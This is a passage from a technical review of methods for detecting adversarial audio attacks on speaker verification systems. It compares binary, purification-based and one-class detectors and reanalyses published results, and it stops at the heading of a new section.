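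The closest available evidence comes from research on detectors of synthetic speech, which are also binary classifiers. In *Training speech deepfake detectors against worst-case filters* (2026), the attacker adapts a filter to the detector. Under this attack, a standard detector had an EER of 14.0%. Training on worst-case filters lowered it to 6.9%, with an improvement in all five training runs. On real-world recordings, the standard detector's EER under attack was 37.2%. Training on worst-case filters lowered it only to 27.8%, and training on random filters left it at 36.7%. On familiar recordings, training against additive noise worked about as well as filter training, but on real-world recordings it gave no protection against the filters. A detector trained against one kind of adversarial change can therefore remain vulnerable to another.

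An image detector's scores can fall sharply if it isn't trained against attackers who target it. In *Learning to Verify* (2026), a detector with this training had an AUC of 81.66% under PGD, and the attackers still evaded it 53.8% of the time. Without this part of its training, the AUC was 0.98% and the attackers evaded it 99.8% of the time. That AUC is far worse than random scoring and means that the detector rated nearly every attacked image as more genuine than nearly every clean one. Speech detectors may behave differently, but the binary ones of Li and colleagues and of Joshi and colleagues (2024) were also trained on fixed collections of attacks that weren't designed to evade them.

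## Why scores fall when the training data covers several victim systems

Even when the attack method and strength are fixed, the perturbation depends on the victim system, because the gradient comes from the victim. Whoever builds a detector therefore has to choose which victims the training data will cover. Joshi and colleagues (2024) trained one detector on attacks against a single victim and another on attacks against four. The second did worse on every measure, with an AUC of 0.961 instead of 0.982 and an EER of 8.89% instead of 6.34%. Much of the fall could come from the mix of attacks rather than the number of victims, because the two data sets also contain different attacks in different proportions.

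### The trace a victim leaves

Joshi and colleagues (2024) built the four-victim data set to test whether the victim system can be identified from the perturbation. All four victims are speaker identification networks trained on VoxCeleb2. Three are residual networks: ResNet34, the smaller LightResNet34, and fwSE-ResNet34, which adds a step that reweights frequency bands. The fourth, ECAPA-TDNN, has a quite different design. A LightResNet34 classifier identified the victim correctly in 72.28% of 6,328 test attacks, where guessing would give 25%.

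| True victim | Labelled LightResNet34 | Labelled ResNet34 | Labelled fwSE-ResNet34 | Labelled ECAPA-TDNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightResNet34 | 81.1% | 12.2% | 5.3% | 1.5% |
| ResNet34 | 24.5% | 54.7% | 19.3% | 1.5% |
| fwSE-ResNet34 | 13.7% | 23.9% | 59.5% | 2.9% |
| ECAPA-TDNN | 4.7% | 1.4% | 1.9% | 92.0% |

Most of the errors are confusions between residual networks. If the only task were to tell ECAPA-TDNN from the other three, the same answers would be right about 96.5% of the time. Joshi and colleagues suspect that ECAPA-TDNN stands out because of its architecture. That is plausible, since the gradient passes back through every layer of the victim to reach the recording.

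The 81.1% for LightResNet34 overstates how well the classifier recognizes attacks on that system. The classifier gave the LightResNet34 label to about 2,040 recordings, when only 1,703 attacks targeted it, and about a third of the labels were wrong. LightResNet34 also had the most training examples.

Some of the classifier's accuracy may come from differences in attack strength. Joshi and colleagues kept only successful attacks, so the perturbations kept for a victim that is harder to fool will tend to be stronger. A classifier could use that difference without detecting anything about the victim's gradient. Comparing victims at equal signal-to-noise ratios would show how much attack strength contributes.

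Perturbations of images also carry a trace of the model they were made to attack. Yao and colleagues attacked 135 image classifiers built from five architectures with different filter sizes, activation functions and shares of weights set to zero. Their network identified the architecture correctly 97.3% of the time from the true perturbation in a Carlini-Wagner attack and 64.1% of the time from an estimated perturbation, compared with 20% for guessing.

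They also found that when an attack transfers easily between two models, it is hard to trace to its source because the models have similar gradients. The residual networks in the speech experiment may be hard to tell apart for the same reason, though Joshi and colleagues did not measure transfer between them.

### Detectors tested on attacks against another victim

A victim's trace does not matter to a detector that relies on something all perturbations share. Li and colleagues (2020) tested this by attacking their three verifiers with BIM at ε = 0.3, training one detector on each set of attacks and testing every detector on all three sets. These are the accuracies:

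| Test attacks | Trained on i-vector attacks | Trained on x-vector attacks | Trained on r-vector attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against i-vector | 99.87% | 99.78% | 99.44% |
| Against x-vector | 99.65% | 99.83% | 99.39% |
| Against r-vector | 72.45% | 76.38% | 99.70% |

The detectors trained on i-vector and x-vector attacks each detect the other type almost perfectly but miss about half of the r-vector attacks. The i-vector detector's EER on r-vector attacks is only 6.27%, which indicates that its scores still separate most of these attacks from unperturbed speech, and that it misses them mainly because its threshold doesn't suit the new victim system.

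Li and colleagues suggest that the scoring back-end is responsible for the drop. Their i-vector and x-vector systems both compare embeddings with PLDA, while the r-vector system uses cosine similarity, and the back-end may shape the perturbation more than the embedding does. Detectors transfer between the i-vector and x-vector systems even though one computes embeddings with a statistical model and the other with a neural network, which supports this explanation. But the r-vector system is also the only one with a residual network, so three systems are too few to separate the two possible causes. Attacking the r-vector network with PLDA scoring instead of cosine would separate them.

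Transfer in the other direction works well. The detector trained on r-vector attacks was more than 99% accurate on attacks against all three victims, and Li and colleagues say the cosine back-end may generalise better. Another possible explanation is that the r-vector perturbations are fainter. BIM can produce perturbations of different sizes against two victims at the same ε, and detectors trained on faint attacks tend to catch stronger ones. Li and colleagues published no perturbation sizes that could be used to test this.

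In this experiment one well-chosen victim was enough to cover all three. No detector in it was trained on several victims at once.

A bigger change of victim system can cause errors that adjusting the threshold won't fix. The signature network of Villalba and colleagues, trained on attacks against speaker identification, correctly classified only 5% of attacks on a speech recognition system. Without retraining the network, they then fitted a PLDA classifier to its signatures using 100 labelled speech recognition files. Accuracy on the other 1,900 files rose to 50%, compared with 20% for guessing among the five classes. The signatures evidently kept some information about the new attacks, but the classifier still labelled 69% of the genuine recordings as attacks, far too many for a working detector.

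### One victim against four

Joshi and colleagues (2024) did not test their detectors on unfamiliar victims. Each detector was tested on attacks against the same victims as in its training data. Both detectors used the same method, with a LightResNet34 classifier working on the denoiser's estimate of the perturbation, but the number of victims was only one of several differences:

| | One victim | Four victims |
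|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.982 | 0.961 |
| Accuracy | 93.7% | 91.1% |
| EER | 6.34% | 8.89% |
| Victims | LightResNet34 | LightResNet34, ResNet34, fwSE-ResNet34, ECAPA-TDNN |
| Attack versions | 8 | 4 |
| Adversarial training utterances | 190,000 | 108,097 |
| Of these, from the four attack versions in both sets | 91,000 | 108,097 |
| Of these, against LightResNet34 | 91,000 | 29,719 |
| Adversarial test utterances | 10,467 | 6,328 |

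Both sets contain FGSM, the L2 and L-infinity versions of PGD, and the L2 version of Carlini-Wagner. The single-victim set also contains BIM, the L1 version of PGD, and the other two Carlini-Wagner versions.

The four-victim detector makes about 40% more mistakes at the equal-error threshold. The share of pairs in which a genuine utterance scores higher than an adversarial one more than doubles, from 1.8% to 3.9%. Accuracy is 100% minus the EER in both cases, so it adds no separate evidence.

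Joshi and colleagues call the drop in scores "understandable" because the four-victim set has only some of the attacks and comparatively little data. They limited it to four attack versions to save computing time and to avoid confusion between norms when identifying victim systems. They did not design it as a controlled comparison with the first set.

The total amount of adversarial training data fell by 43% only because Joshi and colleagues left out four attack versions. The new set has about 19% more examples of the four remaining versions than the old one. The smaller total could therefore lower scores only if training on the missing attacks, such as BIM, also helps a detector recognise the others. Training on BIM might help in this way because BIM is very similar to L-infinity PGD.

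### Training on fewer attack methods

Joshi and colleagues also trained four detectors on the four-victim data, leaving out one attack version each time. These results show whether a narrower training set lowers the scores. Each cell below gives the AUC, then the EER.

| Left out of training | Tested on all four attacks | Tested on the attacks in training | Tested on the left-out attack alone |
|---|---|---|---|
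| Nothing | 0.961, 8.89% | 0.961, 8.89% | – |
| FGSM | 0.968, 8.06% | 0.965, 8.63% | 0.983, 4.46% |
| PGD, L-infinity | 0.967, 7.92% | 0.964, 8.51% | 0.980, 5.12% |
| PGD, L2 | 0.955, 8.94% | 0.954, 8.67% | 0.956, 9.50% |
| Carlini-Wagner, L2 | 0.953, 10.67% | 0.979, 7.13% | 0.916, 14.68% |

Leaving FGSM or L-infinity PGD out of training slightly improved the result on the full test, even though the test still included the omitted attack. Leaving out either of the other two attacks made the result slightly worse. The four detectors, each trained without one attack, averaged an AUC of 0.961 and an EER of 8.90%, practically the same as the detector trained on all four.

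This counts against Joshi and colleagues' explanation. Each of these detectors had both fewer attack versions and less adversarial data, and on average neither reduction had any effect. The evidence is limited, though, because going from eight attack versions to four is a larger change than going from four to three, and the missing versions may have been unusually helpful. The small gains from dropping FGSM or L-infinity PGD could also be due to chance, since there is only one published result per detector.

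The choice of attacks affects the test as well as the training, and the last row of the table is evidence that scores fall because of the test. With Carlini-Wagner L2 left out of both the training and test sets, the detector's AUC is 0.979, only 0.003 below the single-victim figure, although the attacks still target four victims.

### The weight of the hardest attack

A pooled AUC weights each attack by its share of the adversarial test data. Joshi and colleagues do not publish those shares for the four-victim test, but the detector trained without Carlini-Wagner L2 has enough published results to work out the share w of that attack:

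0.953 = w × 0.916 + (1 − w) × 0.979

This gives w = 0.026 / 0.063, or about 0.41. Allowing for rounding in the three AUCs, w lies between 0.40 and 0.43. The calculation assumes all three tests used the same genuine utterances.

A rough estimate from the other data set is similar. In the single-victim test, Carlini-Wagner L2 makes up 35% of the attacks from the four shared versions. If that also holds for the 1,703 LightResNet34 attacks in the four-victim test, about 597 of them are Carlini-Wagner L2. The method keeps searching until it finds a perturbation that works, so it probably succeeds about equally often against every victim. Four victims would then supply about 2,390 such attacks, or 38% of the 6,328. The share is higher than 35% because the other attack methods seem to have succeeded less often against the other three victims, which supplied fewer attacks than LightResNet34 did.

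In the single-victim test, the hardest attack's share is only 17%, or 1,774 of 10,467 utterances. (Joshi and colleagues print a total of 8,788, which would make the share 20%, but that total omits the 1,679 utterances from the L0 version of Carlini-Wagner.) The hardest attack therefore counts for well over twice as much in the four-victim test.

With a share of 17%, the detector trained without Carlini-Wagner L2 would have scored

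0.17 × 0.916 + 0.83 × 0.979 ≈ 0.968

instead of 0.953. That removes about half of its distance from 0.982 without any change to the detector.

The same adjustment for the detector trained on all four attacks needs an assumption, because Joshi and colleagues give only its pooled AUC. If it also scored 0.979 on the three easier attacks, its AUC on Carlini-Wagner L2 must have been about 0.935 to produce the pooled 0.961. With a 17% share for that attack, the pooled AUC would be about 0.972, which again closes about half of the gap.

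Villalba and colleagues' results for each attack provide a separate check on the effect of the attack mix, because their network was trained on a single victim and stays fixed in this calculation. Carlini-Wagner L2 was also the attack that this network most often misclassified as genuine speech. For attacks on speaker identification, weighting its miss rates by the attack shares in the single-victim test gives an average of 1.5%. The AUCs imply that the four-victim test contained 41% Carlini-Wagner L2, 17% FGSM, 19% L-infinity PGD and 23% L2 PGD. Using those shares instead raises the average to 1.9%. For attacks on speaker verification, the same change raises it from 2.6% to 3.4%. The attack mix alone can thus increase misses by a quarter to a third.

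These calculations show that the attack mix could explain much of the fall, but they do not prove that it did. Just over half of the single-victim test consists of attack versions that the four-victim test lacks, and the reweighting assumes these are as hard to detect as FGSM and PGD. The comparison would be much cleaner if both detectors had an AUC for each of the four shared attacks. Joshi and colleagues could calculate these from their existing scores, without retraining.

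### The claim about unknown attacks

In their published abstract, Joshi and colleagues report "no more than a 0.03 drop in performance for unknown attacks". This understates the problem for Carlini-Wagner L2. When they left that attack out of training, the pooled AUC fell by only 0.008, from 0.961 to 0.953, but most of the attacks in the test were familiar. On the unseen attack alone, the detector's AUC was 0.916, which is 0.063 below its own AUC on familiar attacks and 0.045 below the pooled AUC of the detector trained on all the attacks. Its EER was about twice as high on the unseen attack, at 14.68% against 7.13% on the familiar ones. The 0.03 may be the difference between 0.982 and 0.953, which compares detectors trained and tested on different data sets.

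Carlini-Wagner L2 seems to be hard to detect even after training on it, so the attack being new doesn't explain the whole shortfall. If the detector trained on all four attacks scored about 0.935 on this one, leaving it out of training lowered the score by only about 0.02. Unseen FGSM and unseen L-infinity PGD were easier to detect than the attacks in training. These two methods take similar steps, so training on one gives the detector a good example of the other.

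The denoiser may also have made the tests of unseen attacks easier. Joshi and colleagues (2024) reused it from their 2022 work, where they had trained one version on all eight attack versions and another on everything except Carlini-Wagner. They do not specify which one they reused, but both were trained on FGSM and PGD, so the leave-one-out tests withheld those attacks from the classifier but not from the detector as a whole. The denoiser may also have been trained on Carlini-Wagner L2, in which case 0.916 could overstate how well the detector would handle a completely new attack of that kind.

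### Fewer examples and more variety

The four-victim set has more examples of each shared attack version, but they are spread over four systems. Only 29,719 of its training attacks target LightResNet34, about a third as many as the 91,000 in the single-victim set. How much this lowers scores depends on whether training on attacks against one victim helps the detector recognize attacks against another. Li and colleagues' results for i-vector and x-vector attacks suggest that it can help a great deal. The r-vector results suggest that the benefit depends on which two victims are involved.

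Variety among the perturbations could also lower the scores directly. The victim-naming experiment shows that perturbations from the four systems differ, so a detector has to recognise several patterns while still accepting genuine speech. A classifier of limited size, trained for a limited time, may then do slightly worse on each pattern. If so, the AUC for LightResNet34 attacks alone should be lower for the four-victim detector than for the single-victim one. Joshi and colleagues do not break down their detection results by victim, so their results cannot confirm this.

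Yao and colleagues ran the most similar experiment on images, although their networks inferred properties of the victim and did not detect attacks. They first trained a separate network for each of five victim architectures, then one network for all five. The table gives the average accuracy on the three properties that both kinds of network had to infer (filter size, activation function and the share of zero weights). These averages are calculated from their published CIFAR-10 results. The figures for one architecture are averages over the five separate networks.

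| Attack | True perturbation, one architecture | True perturbation, five architectures | Estimated perturbation, one architecture | Estimated perturbation, five architectures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ε = 8/255 | 96.7% | 93.9% | 93.8% | 90.1% |
| PGD, L-infinity, ε = 8/255 | 95.3% | 90.9% | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| PGD, L2, ε = 0.5 | 99.5% | 99.0% | 82.1% | 76.2% |
| Carlini-Wagner, L2 | 96.2% | 92.8% | 63.3% | 58.7% |

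Accuracy fell in every case, by 0.5 to 4.4 percentage points with true perturbations and by 3.7 to 6.2 with estimated ones. The attack method and strength stayed the same within each row, so the attack mix cannot be the cause. Lack of data is also unlikely, because the combined network presumably had about five times as many examples.

This is decent evidence that covering several victims can in itself make a task harder, but detection may not suffer as much. Inferring an activation function requires fine distinctions between perturbations, while a detector only has to determine whether a perturbation is present. The combined network also had to identify the architecture, and it was very small, with about 150,000 parameters in its standard form.

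### A denoiser trained on one victim

Joshi and colleagues' denoiser may have given the single-victim detector an advantage, because they trained it in 2022 on attacks against a single LightResNet34. All the attacks in the single-victim test target that same kind of system, while 73% of those in the four-victim test target the three other systems.

If the denoiser fails to remove part of an unfamiliar perturbation, that part stays in the denoised recording and disappears when the detector subtracts this recording from the original. The classifier then receives a weaker estimate of the perturbation, which looks more like the residue from genuine speech. Joshi and colleagues mentioned in 2022 that neural denoisers tend to do less well on noise that was not in their training data.

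Training both detectors on raw recordings, or retraining the denoiser on all four victims, would show whether the denoiser matters. An AUC for each victim would also help. If the denoiser is lowering the scores, LightResNet34 attacks should be the easiest to detect and ECAPA-TDNN attacks probably among the hardest, even though they are the easiest to match to their victim. As in the comparison of attack mixes, the published results combine groups that need to be examined separately.

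### Chance

Sampling error in the test data is unlikely to explain the whole fall. The EERs differ by 2.55 percentage points, which is nearly six times the standard error of that difference if we count only misses and treat the utterances as independent. The utterances are not independent, so the true multiple is smaller.

Variation between training runs is harder to rule out because Joshi and colleagues published only one result for each detector. Training each detector several times would show whether the difference persists.

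### Experiments that vary the number of sources

As of late 2026, no published speech experiment appears to change only the number of victim systems in a detector's training data. Detectors of generated images and synthetic speech have a similar problem, since their training data can come from one generator or many.

*Community Forensics* (2024) reports that detection improved when the training images came from more generators, even though the total number of images stayed fixed. All the added generators were latent diffusion models, which produce an image by removing noise from a compressed version of it, but detection also improved on images from other kinds of generator. Each generator supplied fewer images as more were added, so the benefit of variety must have outweighed any loss from having fewer examples of each.

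Results for synthetic speech are less encouraging. In *Less is More for Synthetic Speech Detection in the Wild*, Garg, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained detectors on the output of vocoders, programs that turn a compact description of speech into a waveform. The best detector was trained on a single vocoder, HiFi-GAN, and had an average EER of 9.14% over six collections of speech. Detectors trained on all but one of the seven available vocoders had average EERs between 13.78% and 14.79%, even though most of their training sets included HiFi-GAN.

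The seven detectors trained on a single vocoder had equal error rates from 9.14% to 32.37%, with a mean of about 18%. Training on several vocoders was worse than training on the best one but better than picking one at random. Someone who doesn't know in advance which source is best may therefore still prefer to train on several. Li and colleagues' results fit this pattern, since a detector trained only on r-vector attacks worked for all three verifiers, while one trained only on i-vector attacks did not.

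Both of these experiments measured performance at least partly on sources missing from the training data. In the speech experiment, nine of the 12 test vocoders appeared in none of the training sets. Joshi and colleagues, however, measured performance only on the victims they had used in training. A broader training set could lower a detector's score on familiar victims and still raise it on unfamiliar ones. The score on unfamiliar victims is probably more important for a bank, because an attacker can compute a perturbation on any publicly available speaker recognition model. The fall from 0.982 to 0.961 is therefore not a good reason to train on a single victim.

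*Scaling Up AI-Generated Image Detection with Generator-Aware Prototypes* (2025) uses a design that speech researchers could adapt. It pairs 8,000 real images with 8,000 generated ones, which come from one, two, four or eight generators. Each of 1,000 categories has eight generated images, split equally among the generators, so the total and the range of subjects stay the same as the number of generators changes.

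An equivalent test for speech would keep the genuine utterances, attack methods and total number of successful attacks fixed, and divide the attacks among one, two or four victims. Each detector would then need testing on every victim separately, including at least one absent from its training data. Some of the material already exists in the AdvSV 2.0 data set of Wang and colleagues, which has 5,669 PGD recordings for each of four verifiers before any replay through a loudspeaker, though they report their detection results for all victims together.

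## Detectors trained on genuine speech alone

A bank cannot collect examples of every attack it might face, but it has plenty of genuine speech. Several research groups have therefore built detectors that learn from genuine recordings only. Most of these clean the test recording, use the verifier to score the original and the cleaned copy against the enrolled voice, and flag the recording if the two scores differ too much. One-class detectors instead build a model of genuine speech and flag recordings that don't fit it.

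### How a change in score reveals an attack

If s is the verifier's score for the original recording and s′ is its score for the cleaned copy, the detector score is

d = |s − s′|

Cleaning also alters genuine recordings, but their scores hardly change because a good verifier tolerates small changes in sound. A perturbation works only because thousands of tiny changes all push the score in the same direction. Cleaning disrupts these changes, so the score moves back towards its value without the attack. Developers set the threshold by running genuine speech through the detector and choosing the score change that, say, 1% of recordings exceed. Recordings that pass keep their original score.

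Wu, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Sample Detection for Speaker Verification by Neural Vocoders*, cleaned each recording by reducing it to an 80-band spectrogram, which discards the exact timing of the sound waves. They then used a neural vocoder trained on genuine speech to produce a new waveform from the spectrogram. They attacked an x-vector verifier with BIM on the VoxCeleb1 trials. Their ε seems to be measured in steps of 16-bit audio, so ε = 10 is about 0.0003 on a scale from −1 to 1.

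| ε | Verification EER under attack | Verification EER after the vocoder | Detector AUC | Attacks flagged at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 74.04% | 30.37% | 0.965 | 81.60% |
| 10 | 90.57% | 52.20% | 0.991 | 94.76% |
| 15 | 95.66% | 65.75% | 0.996 | 97.56% |
| 20 | 99.33% | 87.58% | 0.999 | 98.92% |

At ε = 20, the verifier is almost useless even after the vocoder cleans the audio, yet the detector catches nearly every attack, because detection only requires the cleaning to change the score, not restore it to its proper value. The cleaning must still damage the attack. When Wu and colleagues replaced the vocoder with a simple smoothing filter, the detection rate at 5% false alarms fell from 68.57% at ε = 5 to 34.54% at ε = 20, presumably because the stronger attacks survived the filter with their scores unchanged.

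The vocoder's training data matters more for detecting faint attacks than strong ones, although they describe the vocoder as independent of the data set. With a vocoder trained on a different collection of speech, the detection rate at 1% false alarms fell by about one percentage point at ε = 20, but from 81.60% to 70.15% at ε = 5.

### Other ways to clean the recording

A vocoder learns to produce realistic speech, and nothing in its training rewards it for exposing attacks. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *LMD*, trained a network for that purpose. It receives the spectrogram and outputs a mask M, a grid of numbers that multiply the spectrogram's cells, so a zero deletes a cell. Training uses only genuine speech and minimises

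L = ‖M‖₁ + λₛ · max(0, |s − s′| − m) + λ_b · ‖M ⊙ (1 − M)‖²

The first term rewards the network for deleting as much as possible. The second penalises it if the genuine speaker's score changes by more than a margin m = 0.05. The third pushes each mask value towards 0 or 1, though one of the two versions omits this term. The trained mask keeps the parts of the recording that identify the speaker and removes the rest, along with any perturbation there.

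Chen and colleagues attacked 1,000 VoxCeleb1 trials with BIM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner at six settings each. They also added white noise to the genuine recordings at the same level as the perturbations, so the detector could not rely on noise level alone. When they mixed the settings of each attack, the EER was at most 5.9% for an ECAPA-TDNN verifier and 10.1% for a residual network. The mask did not clearly beat the vocoder, which detected slightly more BIM attacks at a 1% false-alarm rate. The mask's EER stayed at or below 5.6% against attackers who computed gradients through it, but those attackers did not try to keep the two scores close.

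Neural codecs compress audio by replacing each short stretch of sound with the nearest entries in a learned codebook, which discards fine detail. In *Neural Codec-based Adversarial Sample Detection for Speaker Verification*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2024) compared 15 versions of six codecs on BIM attacks against an x-vector verifier. At ε = 10 and a 1% false alarm rate, the Descript audio codec (DAC) performed best, detecting 97.90% of attacks, while EnCodec detected 31.83%.

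EnCodec probably did badly because it ran at 1.5 kilobits per second, the lowest rate in the comparison. Compression that severe also changes the scores of genuine speech. In *Scalable Ensemble-Based Detection Method Against Adversarial Attacks for Speaker Verification* (Wu, Kuo and colleagues, 2023), EnCodec caught 95.90%. That test used ε = 15, but the vocoder gained less than three points between ε = 10 and ε = 15, so the stronger attack is unlikely to account for the whole difference.

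Wu and colleagues (2023) compared 13 cleaning methods and combined the best six: two vocoders, EnCodec, and random noise at three levels. Each recording yields six score changes, one per method. A Gaussian mixture model, which describes data as a sum of bell curves, learns which combinations of changes occur in genuine speech, and the detector flags unlikely ones. The six-method detector caught 98.63% of attacks at a 1% false alarm rate and 95.15% at 0.01%, where the best vocoder alone caught 86.33%. If the researchers used all the VoxCeleb1 trials, only about four genuine trials determined the 0.01% threshold, so the 95.15% figure is much less certain than the 98.63%.

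In the same comparison, adding random noise 25 decibels below the speech, one of the simplest cleaning methods, caught 97.16% of attacks at 1% false alarms, nearly as many as the best vocoder (97.51%). Two networks designed to remove background noise caught only 44.84% and 34.90%. DAC, tested later under the same conditions, caught 99.32%, more than the whole combination.

The MDD detector of Bai and colleagues (2025) hides random patches covering 10% of the spectrogram and adds noise. A diffusion model then restores the speech with the help of an automatic transcript. The detector caught 98.0% of 1,000 PGD attacks on an ECAPA-TDNN verifier at a 10% false alarm rate. It caught 96.2% when nothing was hidden. It caught only 80.4% when half the spectrogram was hidden, because the model could no longer restore the voice.

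Bai and colleagues (2025) also report that DAC caught only 74.7% of these attacks, but they had retrained it on the small speech dataset they used for MDD. The retrained codec raised the verifier's EER on genuine trials from 1.4% to 33.0%, so it was badly distorting the voices. In later tests by Bai and colleagues (2026), the publicly released DAC raised the EER only from 1.25% to 1.70%. The comparison therefore shows that codecs need a lot of training data, not that they detect attacks badly.

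The 2026 method, PnP, adds noise that a network partly tailors to each recording. It is mainly a purifier, and unlike the other methods it trains on attacks. The network learns to keep the verifier's embeddings of both the genuine and the attacked recording close to that of the genuine original. It trained on 50-step PGD attacks on ECAPA-TDNN, the same kind used in the detection test, so its result gives little evidence of how well it detects unfamiliar attacks.

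| Cleaning method | Verifier | Attack | Attacks flagged at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural vocoder | x-vector | BIM, ε = 10 | 94.76% |
| Neural codec (DAC) | x-vector | BIM, ε = 10 | 97.90% |
| Six methods combined | x-vector | BIM, ε = 15 | 98.63% |
| Neural codec (DAC) | x-vector | BIM, ε = 15 | 99.32% |
| Learned mask | ECAPA-TDNN | BIM, six strengths | 91.07% |
| Neural vocoder | ECAPA-TDNN | BIM, six strengths | 93.15% |
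| Masked diffusion (MDD) | ECAPA-TDNN | PGD, 50 steps | 94.10% |
| Plain random noise | ECAPA-TDNN | PGD, 50 steps | 94.55% |
| Learned noise (PnP) | ECAPA-TDNN | PGD, 50 steps | 96.60% |

Rows are comparable only if they share a verifier and an attack, and even then the MDD figure comes from different trials than the two below it. Among rows that share both, the differences are modest, and plain noise, which needs no training, performs about as well as a diffusion model.

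### FraudWhistler and unstable scores

FraudWhistler, by Wang and colleagues (2024), distorts a recording instead of carefully cleaning it. It makes eight altered copies by adding noise or echo, compressing the recording, rounding its samples, or deleting short stretches or narrow frequency bands. The recogniser scores every copy. The detector collects the eight changes in score, their mean, maximum, range and variance, and the differences between copies given the same distortion at two strengths.

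FraudWhistler uses a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around its training examples. It was trained on 700 genuine utterances by ten speakers. On verification, it flagged 87.8% of attacks and 5.7% of genuine recordings. The published accuracy of 98.7% is an average over verification and two identification tasks.

The detector's accuracy on replayed audio was above 96% with every recording device, but that figure includes attacks that failed to fool the recogniser even without the detector. With loud background noise, the unprotected recogniser already resisted at least 95% of the replayed attacks, so a high score in those conditions is weak evidence that the detector works. Wang and colleagues report only 2% extra computing time, but this appears to leave out the time the recogniser spends processing the eight additional copies.

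### Attacks made against a different verifier

In the tests described so far, the attacker targeted the same verifier that computed the detector's scores. Chen and colleagues (2022) also made attacks on one of their two verifiers and used the other for both verification and detection. On these transferred attacks, all seven score-change detectors in their comparison, including the vocoder and both versions of the mask, had EERs between 36% and 57%.

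For example, with invented numbers, suppose a verifier accepts scores above 0.30 and an impostor's unaltered recording scores 0.05. A white-box attack might raise the score to 0.80, and cleaning might lower it to 0.30, a change of 0.50. A perturbation made for another verifier might raise the score only to 0.33, which is still enough to be accepted, and cleaning might lower it to 0.25. Cleaning genuine speech could easily change its score by the same 0.08.

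Many transferred attacks fail, so cleaning has hardly any change to reverse. In this experiment, at most 23% of them fooled the verifier. Chen and colleagues repeated some of the tests without the failed attacks. For 20-step BIM attacks on ECAPA-TDNN, the EER was then 42% with the vocoder and 32% and 22% with the two masks. These EERs are better but still far too high for practical use, and they were probably measured on few attacks.

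A binary classifier does not have this weakness, because it detects the perturbation itself and does not use the verifier's score. It can flag an attack that barely changed the score, provided the perturbation resembles those in its training data.

### A sphere around genuine speech

One-class detectors of the kind proposed by Wang and colleagues (2025) do not need the verifier either. A network turns each recording into a point z in a space with many dimensions, and training looks for a small sphere, with centre c and radius R, that contains the points for genuine speech. For n genuine recordings, the objective is to minimise

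R² + (1/n) Σ max(0, ‖zᵢ − c‖² − R²)

The first term keeps the sphere small, and the second penalises recordings that lie outside it. At test time, the detector scores each recording by its distance from the centre and flags it if that distance exceeds R.

As printed, this objective does not determine a useful radius. Shrinking R² by some amount lowers the first term by that amount and raises the second by at most as much, so the radius can shrink until every training recording is on or outside the sphere. One-class methods usually give the second term more weight to prevent this. This flaw does not affect the AUC, which depends only on the order of the distances. Wang and colleagues took their threshold from a validation set, and chose both it and the final model by EER. Computing an EER requires adversarial recordings, so attacks presumably influenced the detector somewhat even though it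 did not train on them.

Variation in genuine speech is the main difficulty for these detectors. Wang and colleagues trained on Libri-Light, a collection of audiobooks with steady reading and little noise. They tested on other Libri-Light recordings and on VoxCeleb2, which comes from YouTube and contains background noise and sometimes several speakers. The VoxCeleb2 recordings differ greatly from the audiobooks for reasons unrelated to attacks. The plain one-class detector flagged 65.7% of genuine VoxCeleb2 speech but only 61.9% of the adversarial recordings.

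The full method, CODA-OCC, makes two changes. The first is to use several layers of wav2vec 2.0, a network pretrained on large amounts of speech. Its early layers represent mainly sound, and later ones represent phonetic classes and words. Each layer gets its own sphere, and training keeps the centres of the spheres apart so that the layers do not all encode the same information.

The second change aligns the two sources of genuine speech. Libri-Light (S) and VoxCeleb2 (T) each get a sphere, and the objective becomes

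R_S² + R_T² + P_S + P_T + ‖c_S − c_T‖² + MMD

P_S and P_T penalise recordings outside each sphere, in the same form as before. The next term draws the two centres together. The last term, the maximum mean discrepancy, measures the overall difference between the two sources' features. Training therefore favours features that audiobooks and YouTube clips share.

### Results on AdvSV 2.0

Wang and colleagues tested these detectors on their own data set, AdvSV 2.0, which has 629,735 adversarial recordings made with PGD against four verifiers and against groups of three. They played about 93% of the recordings through one of three loudspeakers and re-recorded them on one of three phones, 30 centimetres away in a soundproof studio. For some attacks, they used a network that imitates the loudspeaker and phone to find perturbations that still work after replay. This doubled the success rate of replayed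 white-box attacks on the RawNet verifier, to 66.9%.

| Detector | EER | AUC | False alarms, Libri-Light | False alarms, VoxCeleb2 | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocoder and score change | 19.8% | 0.90 | 5.2% | 17.3% | 30.0% |
| Plain one-class | 37.4% | 0.67 | 8.0% | 65.7% | 38.1% |
| One-class, separate spheres for layers | 18.1% | 0.88 | 2.9% | 33.2% | 18.2% |
| One-class, aligned sources | 13.5% | 0.93 | 5.0% | 20.9% | 14.0% |
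| CODA-OCC (both changes) | 11.2% | 0.95 | 2.6% | 19.9% | 11.2% |

Wang and colleagues call the false alarm rate "FAR" and the miss rate "FRR". In papers on verification, the same abbreviations usually mean false acceptance and false rejection of speakers.

Alignment helps more than adding data alone. A plain one-class detector trained on both sources together still had an EER of 30.7%. But CODA-OCC flags about one in five genuine VoxCeleb2 recordings, even though it used other VoxCeleb2 speech for alignment. The experiment does not test a third source, such as a bank's phone calls.

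The vocoder method's miss rate of 30.0% is consistent with the weakness against transferred attacks. The method computed its scores with a ResNet verifier, and about 52% of the recordings in AdvSV 2.0 come from attacks that did not target ResNet, either alone or as part of a group of verifiers. Wang and colleagues give the same explanation, but they do not report the miss rate separately for each targeted verifier.

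### Replay as a possible giveaway

Wang and colleagues do not report replaying the genuine test speech, which they took directly from Libri-Light and VoxCeleb2. A detector could therefore do well by recognising the effects of a loudspeaker and a phone, as happened in their earlier AdvSV experiment.

The detector could also be distinguishing the recordings by length. The adversarial recordings last 4.6 seconds on average, compared with 7.7 seconds for the VoxCeleb2 recordings and 19 seconds for the Libri-Light ones. If the detector processes whole recordings, some of its features may vary with length.

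These differences probably favour the one-class detectors over the vocoder. A one-class detector measures how far a recording is from ordinary speech, and replay increases that distance. A score-change detector such as the vocoder compares two versions of the same replayed recording, so the replay affects both scores. This may partly explain CODA-OCC's lead over the vocoder, 11.2% against 19.8%. AdvSV 2.0 contains 45,352 recordings without replay. Separate results for those, with genuine speech cut to the same length, would show how much of the lead remains.

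### Comparison with binary classifiers

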